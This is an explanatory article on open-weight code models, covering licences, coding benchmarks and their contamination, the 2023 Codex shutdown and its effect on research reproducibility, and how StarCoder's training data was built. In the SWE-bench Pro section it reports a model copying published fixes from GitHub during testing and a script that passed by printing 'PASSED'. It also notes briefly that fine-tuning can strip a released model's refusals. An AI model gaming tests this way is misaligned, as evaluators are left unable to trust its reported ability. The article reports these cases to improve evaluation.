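# Open-weight code models and the move of code reasoning from closed to open releases

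## What open-weight code models are and how they are tested

An open-weight code model is a language model that can write and edit computer programs and whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The working model consists of these weights and an architecture, which specifies the calculations to run on them. When OpenAI described Codex, one of the first strong code models, in 2021, it kept the weights private and offered the model through its products. By 2026, many developers, a good number of them Chinese, were publishing the weights of code models not far behind the best closed ones.

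Training begins with a large body of text split into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each position in the text, the model computes the probability of every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After billions of such steps, the model can continue text that was not in its training data. It writes a program by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

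A language model needs no special design to work with code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took OpenAI's general GPT models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Starting with models already trained on ordinary text made the training faster but, to the researchers' surprise, did not improve the result, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. A second round of fine-tuning, on short functions known to work, raised the share of test problems the model solved on the first try from 28.8% to 37.7%.

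### What a download allows

A closed model runs on computers that its developer or an approved host controls. People send it text and receive text back through an app or an API, an interface that programs use to send requests to a model running elsewhere.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, which keeps private code on those machines. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for more than 30 governments and international bodies, lists this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. People with the weights can also inspect the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it on any data, whereas closed developers that offer fine-tuning set the terms. A developer can change or retire a model behind an API at any time, but a researcher who saved the weights can repeat an experiment years later on exactly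 the same model.

Running the largest models takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). When he wrote, seven companies were already renting out access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. So plenty of people also use open-weight models through an API, though they can choose and switch hosts.

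*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of openness, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models released in full. The levels below follow a later version of that scale in work by Bengio and colleagues.

| Level of access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model inside an application | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other programs | Claude 4 |
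| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, through the developer's service | GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and training code | Also study the data and repeat the training | BLOOM (with limits on use) |

Journalists and companies often call everything in the last two rows "open source", but most releases leave out the training data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the benefits and risks depend on which parts a developer publishes. With the weights alone, an outsider can measure what a model does but cannot search its training data to find out why, or to check whether the data included the answers to a test.

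### Licences

A licence sets the terms for using the downloaded weights. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which come from ordinary software, let anyone use, change and sell the work, with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights.

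Use-restricted licences also allow free use and modification but forbid certain purposes. The best-known family is OpenRAIL. BigCode, the research collaboration behind the StarCoder models, wrote a version for code, and slides by Li (2023) give malware generation as an example of a use it restricts. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must attach the same or similar restrictions. Such a licence is not open source under the standard definition, which does not allow licences to restrict fields of use.

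A developer can publish a model under Apache 2.0 and put the forbidden uses in a separate policy, roughly as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models. Chae and colleagues argue that this fails legally, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, does not require the user to accept anything, and already lists every condition on redistribution. The separate policy then contradicts the licence, and the licence will often prevail. US courts have also been sceptical of terms behind a link that nobody had to click. Even a well-drafted restriction is hard to enforce, since the developer cannot see what people do with the weights on their own machines. I expect such terms to constrain companies with lawyers far more than malware authors.

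Custom commercial licences mostly protect the developer's business. Meta's community licence for Llama 3.1 allows broad use but, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), sets naming conditions and requires very large platforms to request separate permission. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets people use, modify and sell the model free of charge, but a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The licence's only term on harmful use is a line about obeying the law. According to Willison, the licence for the previous model, K2, added only the display rule to the MIT text.

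The legal basis for licensing weights is uncertain, because weights are neither prose nor source code. Copyright requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues think courts are more likely than not to deny it to weights, though there is no settled precedent. If courts did so, a licence that is purely a grant of copyright would have little legal force.

### Why a release is final

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once or switch the model off. The developer can do neither after releasing a model's weights. Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it or upload it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

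The developer of a closed model can guard against harmful use by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and watching accounts for abuse. Only the trained refusals remain once the weights are released, and users can remove them by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer therefore has to judge what the model could do after other people have altered it.

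### From short functions to contest problems

That judgement and any comparison between open and closed models depend on measuring ability. Researchers used to score generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. This was a poor guide because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues ran the code instead. Their test, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems, each giving the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model's answer counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the output. Each problem has 7.7 of these tests on average.

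A model produces different answers on different tries, so the score depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries passes. Making exactly k tries per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew a larger number of samples, n, counted the c correct ones, and calculated for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is thus the chance of drawing nothing but failures.

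Suppose 3 of 10 samples are correct. For k = 1, the chance of drawing a failure is 7/10, so pass@1 is 30%. For k = 5, there are 252 possible choices, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Calculating pass@5 from the 30% success rate as 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%. Chen and colleagues show that this second method, when applied to estimated success rates, gives results that are too low on average.

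A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which of the k programs works. With 100 tries per problem, the better version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems. When the researchers picked one program per problem without running the tests, choosing the one the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5% of problems.

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because public repositories already contained solutions to many existing problems. When test problems or their answers appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model's score reflects memory as well as skill. Writing new problems helps only until they are published, and Chen and colleagues released HumanEval on GitHub immediately.

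*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by scoring each model only on problems newer than its training data. It used 511 dated problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. DeepSeek's code model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, GPT-4o on those after October 2023, and Mistral's Codestral on those after January 2024. These staggered dates are fairly good evidence of contamination, since one would expect the models to drop together if the newer problems were just harder. Some fine-tuned open models also did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench, so anyone judging them by HumanEval alone would have overrated them.

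Contest problems are a natural way to test code reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps in text before it writes the final program. The model might restate the problem, try a method, find a case where the method fails and switch to another. Bengio and colleagues report that using more computing power on such steps has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

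### Repairs in real repositories

Most programming work is changing existing software. A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the standard test for coding agents. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and in 2024 published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that seemed fair.

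The selection left in many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed, and 59.4% of them had serious faults. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the task never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless its author happens to choose the same name. OpenAI also had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, though OpenAI did not estimate how much that raised their scores.

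*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had meanwhile introduced a longer test, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues published only 731 tasks, all from projects under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. They reasoned that companies would exclude such code from their training data for legal reasons. Another 858 tasks remain private, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the start-up tasks. Deng and colleagues attributed the gap to the difficulty of business code. Contamination would also raise the public score relative to the start-up score, and it is impossible to separate the two effects from the scores alone.

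OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. The strongest systems now solve nearly all of the 642 that remain.

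They also found agents looking up the answers during the test, which is a different problem from contamination. One model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks when the testers blocked the site. Under the old grading, a script that repaired nothing and replaced Python with a program printing "PASSED" got full marks. The new version cuts off the network and grades each repair in a clean copy of the project, but it cannot stop a model from reproducing a fix it saw in training.

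Some newer tests therefore use tasks that were not already public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks written by experts, 76 of them private. Open-weight models have a small advantage here because testers can run them locally, without sending private tasks to the developer being tested. Deng and colleagues ran open-weight models locally on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

### The software around the model

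An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares a bare command-line scaffold with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool (which shares a name with the 2021 model). GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of tasks with the bare scaffold and 54.7% with Codex CLI, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano solved 37.4% and 52.1%. A developer's reported score can also be lower than the score in the bare scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the bare scaffold, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

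Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. The accuracy gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Token use could vary much more than accuracy, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. In their main comparison, most of the Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' own scaffolds, while the open-weight models ran in a generic one. A difference of a point or two between an open and a closed model in that comparison may therefore not come from the weights.

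## OpenAI Codex and research that depended on a closed model

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters. In May 2020 it gathered the Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories and discarded files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. It trained the models for 100 billion tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer used many tokens for indentation, so Chen and colleagues added special tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

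The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters and public weights, solved 11.4%. A Codex model a twentieth the size of GPT-J did about as well as GPT-J, probably in large part because only 8% of GPT-J's training data was code from GitHub. Codex still did poorly on descriptions that chained many operations together, and it sometimes applied an operation to the wrong variable.

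Outsiders could use only models derived from these, through OpenAI's API and GitHub Copilot. Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, ran on a separate production version. Researchers who tested "Codex" were therefore testing derived models rather than the ones described in the paper. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) pointed out that the strongest code models were not public and that outsiders did not know exactly what data Codex was trained on. It also introduced an open alternative, PolyCoder, which was better than Codex at predicting C code.

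### Three days' notice

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed customers that it would shut down the Codex API that Thursday, ending access to four models, including the widely used code-davinci-002. A user copied the email into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In the email, OpenAI described Codex as a free, limited beta, said that its newer GPT-3.5 models had improved at coding tasks, and told everyone to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo. For some users, switching required more than changing the model name. One developer in the thread used prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, but GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only about 4,000, half as many as Codex.

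Researchers objected to losing the exact model behind their results. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a newsletter article from that week, counted 96 papers on a single preprint site since August 2021 that had Codex in their abstracts. The count misses papers published elsewhere and includes any that only mention Codex, so it is a rough guide to how many papers depended on the model. The article's main argument, which does not rely on the count, is that if someone repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different result, there is no way to find out whether the cause is the model or a mistake in the original paper.

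The closure of Codex also affected research that was not about code. jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on prompting methods for a set of school mathematics problems, complained on Twitter that the papers of the past year had all used code-davinci-002. One person replied by asking who could have failed to foresee the closure of a third party's closed API, and said academics should use open-source tools. Another saw a real scholarly concern but warned against putting too much effort into the behaviour of particular models when the best ones keep changing. That warning applies more to papers about Codex itself than to papers that compared prompting methods, which needed only a decent model that would stay the same.

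Willison (2023) called OpenAI's decision to discontinue support for the Codex API a strategic misstep, because giving three days' notice made OpenAI look like an unstable platform just as competition was growing.

Within days OpenAI partly reversed its decision to shut down Codex. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model", and promised continued support for researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, added that Codex had been a free beta with heavy rate limits from the start. Researchers now had to apply for access through a form. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI alone decided who got access, did not define "researcher", and offered access only "for a limited period of time".

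That period lasted a little over nine months. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June, so the model was still running then. The company's *Deprecations* gives its final shutdown date as 4 January 2024. Customers who already had it on Microsoft's cloud service could keep using it until 5 July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

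### An attempt to repeat papers from 2024

The loss of Codex also affected later research. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of recent papers that used OpenAI's models in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025). They began with about 425 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). A keyword search found 109 candidates, and a manual check left 78 that had run experiments with language models. They then added seven papers from the 2024 Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE), all with a badge from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which certifies research code and data.

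Of these 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI models, either as the main model or for comparison. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete, working code and data, and 13 of those turned out to be unusable, leaving five.

The team packaged each of the five experiments with the software it needed and repaired what they could without changing how the experiment worked. They did not ask the original researchers for help because they wanted an independent test. They ran each experiment up to 30 times, stopping earlier if the cost reached about $500. They then calculated a 95% interval from the spread of results and judged a published figure likely to be reproducible if it fell inside that interval.

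| Task | Published figures compared with the reruns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | 79.9% success from Python, against 46–55%; 85.5% from Go, against 50–55% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | None inside the interval | Not reproduced |
| Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 5 of 26 inside | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ | About two-thirds inside | Partly reproduced |
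| Parsing software logs | 25 of 32 inside, most others close | Partly reproduced |

The summarising study ran most of its experiments on code-davinci-002, so nobody could repeat them. Only its GPT-3.5 Turbo results could still be checked. The paper proposed adding certain facts about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this still helped slightly with Java, but it produced worse summaries of Python and PHP than the simpler prompt.

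"Partly reproduced" can also overstate how well a study's results were reproduced. In one set-up of the security study, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs, so many different published figures would have fallen within that range.

Most failures had ordinary causes. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had gaps too large to fill. Eight did not specify a model beyond "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 promising papers, six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of supporting software, five had faulty code, and five depended on retired models. A year after the conferences, half of the papers with the ACM's "reusable" badge failed the badge's requirements.

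Model retirement was the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. Downloadable weights would have removed it, but would not have fixed the missing files or broken code. Angermeir and colleagues did not repeat any papers built solely on open-weight models, so their results cannot show whether such papers are easier to reproduce. They also usually could not tell why a figure had changed. For example, the translation paper identified its model only as GPT-4, so they had to pick a version. The mismatch could have come from that choice, their rebuilt software or an error in the paper.

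Their own reruns soon became impossible to repeat too. They had used gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 in four of the five studies, and their paper appeared at ICSE in April 2026. Four days after the conference ended, OpenAI announced that it would shut down both models on 23 October, according to a later edition of its *Deprecations*.

### Running the same model

"Reproducible" can mean that others can run the same model, get the same numbers, or find out why the result came about. Access to the model's weights helps with each to a different degree.

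Open weights help most with the problem that a closed model can change while its name stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the versioning problem and cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%.

Saved weights avoid this problem, but researchers still have to say which ones they used. A developer can replace or remove the files on Hugging Face, so Michaelov and colleagues recommend noting the source and date of the download and, where possible, keeping a copy. A checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents, lets others confirm they have the same file. Even then, many university groups could rerun small code models but not the largest ones.

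### Getting the same numbers

The same weights can give different answers because programs usually choose each token partly at random. The model gives every possible next token i a score s(i), and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The program picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, by convention, it always picks the token with the highest score. At temperatures above 0, researchers can make the random choices repeat by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates them.

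Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips add many numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. They matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, because a small change can send a token through different ones.

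Many people also run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. Quantization changes the weights slightly, and the changes depend on the method. A 4-bit copy may be good enough for daily work, but a researcher checking a published score needs to know whether the original experiment used one. Using an open-weight model through an API brings back some of the uncertainty of a closed one, since the host chooses the precision and the software.

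The practical goal in reproducing an experiment is a similar spread of results over many runs. Anyone with saved weights and the necessary hardware can run the experiment another 30 times under the recorded settings, but a researcher who ran it only once on code-davinci-002 can never find out whether that run was typical.

### Explaining a result

The developer of a closed product may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other tools to the language model, and users see only the final output. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a system that does better at arithmetic because it can call a calculator. Someone who tests such a system through a chat window might attribute the calculator's results to the model. With the weights, researchers can run the model on its own, read the probability it gives each token and examine its internal calculations.

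If OpenAI had published the weights of both model versions, researchers could have investigated why the prompt stopped helping with Python and PHP. They could have given both versions identical prompts, confirmed that the model was responsible, and looked for what had changed inside it. They might still not have learned why training produced the change, because that can require the training data or code. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that weights alone are only sometimes enough for research into a model's mechanisms.

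### What closed models still allow

A closed model is good enough for some purposes. One success proves that a task is possible, even if the model later disappears. People can also check some outputs without knowing their origin, for example by running a program against a thorough set of tests.

Researchers can request a dated version of an OpenAI model, or snapshot, so that an update does not change the model halfway through a study. In March 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil. It now keeps them much longer, but not indefinitely. The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones, including its newer Codex variants, unless safety or compliance requires less. Yet on 14 October 2026 it gave three months'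 notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which look like generally available models. Researchers also rely on OpenAI's promise not to alter snapshots. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that promise, but too few of the papers they examined had specified a snapshot.

Researchers can also save every answer they receive. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research ideas, comes with the raw API responses, and its analysis programs read from those files. Others can then recalculate the scores or grade the answers differently after the models are no longer available. If the summarising study's code-davinci-002 outputs had been complete and public, a sceptic could have rescored them, but could not have used them to try a new prompt or measure how much the answers varied beyond the saved runs.

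The best reason to study a closed model is that many programmers use one. In *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*, Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024) asked whether the OpenAI models behind Copilot, which learned mostly from public code, worked equally well on Microsoft's private code. Performance on the private code was about the same for C# but significantly worse for C++. They attributed the drop to differences in how programmers name variables and functions. An open-weight model might have been easier to study, but the results would not have shown how Copilot's models behaved. Even with open weights, outsiders could not fully repeat the study because they cannot get Microsoft's code.

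### Current guidelines

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight guidelines by 22 researchers, last revised in June 2026. The guidelines require researchers to report the exact model version, the date of the experiment and the settings they chose, and to publish their prompts unless confidentiality prevents it. They recommend also reporting default settings, checksums and any quantization, and repeating experiments to show how much the results vary. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) is a companion guideline on prompts.

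Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers include an open-weight model as a baseline when they can choose the model. They prefer one with public training data, so that others can check for contamination. A study of programmers at work with Copilot, however, may have no sensible way to swap in another model, and the researchers should then acknowledge the limitation. Baltes and colleagues also admit that open models often trail the best closed ones and can be expensive and awkward to run.

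An open baseline gives later researchers one part of the study that they can repeat and shows whether a finding depends on a single product, although it doesn't preserve the closed model's results. If the summarising study's prompt had helped an open-weight model in all three languages, the study's claim would have been stronger from the start, and anyone could still check it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) includes such a baseline, testing a locally run open-weight model, fixed to an exact revision, alongside two commercial models.

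*LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a systematic review, checked published studies for nine kinds of information that others would need to repeat them. The date of the experiment and an open baseline appeared considerably less often than other items, even though all the studies had passed peer review. Adding a date costs nothing, so expense cannot explain why studies left it out.

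## StarCoder and OpenCoder: releasing the training data as well as the weights

Researchers who lost access to Codex could switch to a model with downloadable weights, but they could not find out what code most of these models were trained on. In September 2022, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow set up BigCode to build a code model whose training data anyone could inspect. More than 600 people had joined by May 2023, when BigCode released its main model, StarCoder. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone could join a working group, and a steering committee led by one person from each company broke ties as a last resort.

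### Choosing code by its licence

BigCode began with The Stack, a public collection of source code. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) report that they gathered the names of 221 million GitHub repositories and managed to download 137 million of them. These contained 51.8 billion files, of which only about a tenth were unique.

The team kept only code under permissive licences. If a repository's owner had not recorded a licence on GitHub, a program searched the files for licence texts. More than 80% of the repositories had no licence that the program could recognise. The team left out code under copyleft licences such as the GPL because supporters of those licences had objected that models trained on the code might violate the terms. Selecting by licence reduced the code in 30 common languages from 29 terabytes to 3.1. The later version used for StarCoder covers more languages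 and takes up 6.4 terabytes.

The sorting was imperfect. Kocetkov and colleagues at first counted three weaker copyleft licences as permissive, and removed that code only after finishing their experiments. They also accepted any file that appeared in at least one permissively licensed repository, so restricted code that a programmer had wrongly copied into such a repository ended up in The Stack.

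### Removing duplicates

Programmers copy each other's projects and change a few lines, so many files that are not identical are still nearly the same. To find them, BigCode treated each file as a set of short token sequences and measured the overlap between two sets, A and B, with the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two files is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. If 100 sequences appear in either file and 80 of them appear in both, the similarity is 0.8. For StarCoder, the threshold for a near-duplicate was 0.7.

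Comparing billions of files pair by pair is infeasible, so BigCode used a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence in a file into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each file. The chance that two files have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with a few hundred hash functions gives each file a short fingerprint, and the program compares only files whose fingerprints partly match.

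Near-duplicates made up 38.6% of the permissively licensed files in The Stack and more than half of their volume. Kocetkov and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on the permissively licensed Python files, with and without near-duplicates. Given 100 tries per problem, the model trained on all of these files solved 27.2% of HumanEval, and the one trained without near-duplicates solved 37.0%, about the same as a Codex model of similar size (36.3%). A model trained on code under all licences, also without near-duplicates, solved 44.0%, so limiting the data to permissively licensed code lowered the score by 7 percentage points.

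Having the data also let the team check for contamination. They found HumanEval problems in 292 of the remaining permissively licensed Python files. Removing those files changed the score by only one point, perhaps because such small models memorise little.

### Letting authors opt out

A search tool called "Am I in The Stack" lets programmers check whether the collection includes their code. Those who object can fill in a form, and BigCode then leaves their repositories out of the next version. Anyone who downloads The Stack must agree to use the latest version.

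*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal et al., 2023) reports that only 44 people had opted out of having their code in the training data when BigCode prepared it. Some of them thought BigCode should have asked first, or that using their work without payment was unfair. Others worried about legal liability or personal information in their files, and some thought their code was too bad to learn from. BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out.

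The low number of opt-outs is weak evidence of consent, since most of the code's authors had probably never heard of The Stack. Opting out also does not remove copies of the code in other people's repositories or change models already trained on it.

### Removing personal data

Public code contains names, email addresses, passwords and keys, which are secret codes that give programs access to online services. BigCode paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark such details in 12,000 files, then used the marked files to train a small model to find these details. Simple text patterns had worked well for email addresses but badly for keys, where fewer than 4% of the matches were real. The trained model found 81% of the keys in the test files, and 62% of its matches were real.

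BigCode replaced most of the personal details it found in StarCoder's training data with placeholders. It gave up on detecting usernames in code because its detection model too often failed to distinguish them from other text. Li and colleagues warn that StarCoder may still produce personal data.

### Training and results

BigCode selected 86 languages from The Stack, accidentally leaving out Swift, and asked volunteers to look through samples for files that were not normal human-written code. It also added GitHub discussions and records of code changes, and removed files containing problems or solutions from several benchmarks.

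BigCode trained StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. In about half of the code files, it moved a middle section to the end so the model would learn to fill a gap using the code on both sides, which is useful when a programmer is typing in the middle of a file. Training took about 320,000 GPU-hours, or 26 days on 512 Nvidia A100s. BigCode then fine-tuned the model on 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder.

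StarCoder, an open model, caught up with code-cushman-001, the OpenAI model that Copilot first used, but not with OpenAI's stronger code-davinci-002. On HumanEval, StarCoder solved 33.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 33.5% for code-cushman-001 and 45.9% for code-davinci-002. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 more realistic data-science problems, StarCoder solved 26.0% and code-cushman-001 18.1%.

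### Tracing output to its source

Code models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Permissive licences usually require people to keep the copyright notice, so a programmer who uses copied code needs to know where it came from. BigCode built a two-step check for copied code into a demonstration for the code editor VS Code.

The quick first step uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions turn each 50-character string from the training data into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To check a new string, the program looks at the bits in that string's positions. If any of them is 0, the string was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, though other strings may have set the same bits by chance. The filter is 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the training data.

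If there is a match, the user can search the training files for the original file and repository. The tools cannot distinguish protected work from standard lines that thousands of programmers write, and they miss code that was not in the training data. Still, if a model's training data is secret, only the company that trained it can build such a check.

### Is a restricted licence open source?

BigCode released StarCoder under its OpenRAIL-M licence, which restricts how the model can be used, partly because The Stack might still contain malware. BigCode had removed 654 files that a scanner flagged as unsafe, but the scanner could have missed others. BigCode also chose not to publish the malicious code it had identified, even though security researchers might have found it useful.

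The preamble to StarCoder's licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, describes openness as letting people use and modify the model, and share commercial versions, without paying royalties. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition is stricter. It does not allow use restrictions, even widely accepted ones such as a ban on writing malware, so the licence does not meet it.

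Restrictions can also deter people with harmless plans. In *License*, a Hugging Face thread about a fine-tuned version of the model, Asaf-Yehudai reported hearing from lawyers that the licence could limit commercial use, and suggested MIT or Apache 2.0. A member of a Hugging Face team replied that fine-tuned versions had to inherit the original licence. The licence does allow commercial use, but a company has to check the restrictions and pass them on, which is more work than using a model under MIT terms.

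None of the definition's ten criteria, as listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), mentions training data. A model with secret data and an Apache 2.0 licence can therefore meet a standard that StarCoder fails. The Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI, from 2024, also requires detailed information about the data. StarCoder does well on that requirement but still fails because of its licence. The data matters more than the licence restrictions to someone trying to reproduce a result or find out what a model has memorised, but the restrictions matter more to a company that wants to build a product without legal review.

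### Code Llama keeps its data private

Later in 2023, Meta released Code Llama, which was better than StarCoder, but did not release the training data. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's general model, Llama 2, was trained on another 500 billion tokens. It says that 85% of the training samples came from "publicly available code" but does not list the repositories. A version with 34 billion parameters, trained further on Python, solved 53.7% of the problems in HumanEval. Even the 7-billion-parameter Python version, less than half the size of StarCoder, solved 38.4%.

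Rozière and colleagues did explain parts of their method. To teach Code Llama to follow instructions, they had Llama 2 write 62,000 interview-style programming questions. A small Code Llama model wrote tests and ten solutions for each distinct question, and the researchers kept the first solution that passed. They combined the resulting 14,000 or so examples with a private set of instruction data that Meta had collected for Llama 2.

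The Code Llama team also found that starting from Llama 2 worked better than training the same architecture on code alone with the same budget. The Codex team had seen no such benefit from starting with a model trained on ordinary text. Outsiders could use Code Llama commercially and fine-tune it, but could not work out how much of its lead over StarCoder came from Llama 2 and how much from better code data.

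### StarCoder2 and the files without a licence

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes BigCode's next release, which took its code from Software Heritage, a non-profit source code archive. The new training set has more than 900 billion tokens, four times as many as the first. The models have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. BigCode published the archive's permanent identifier for each source file, so others can look up which code was used.

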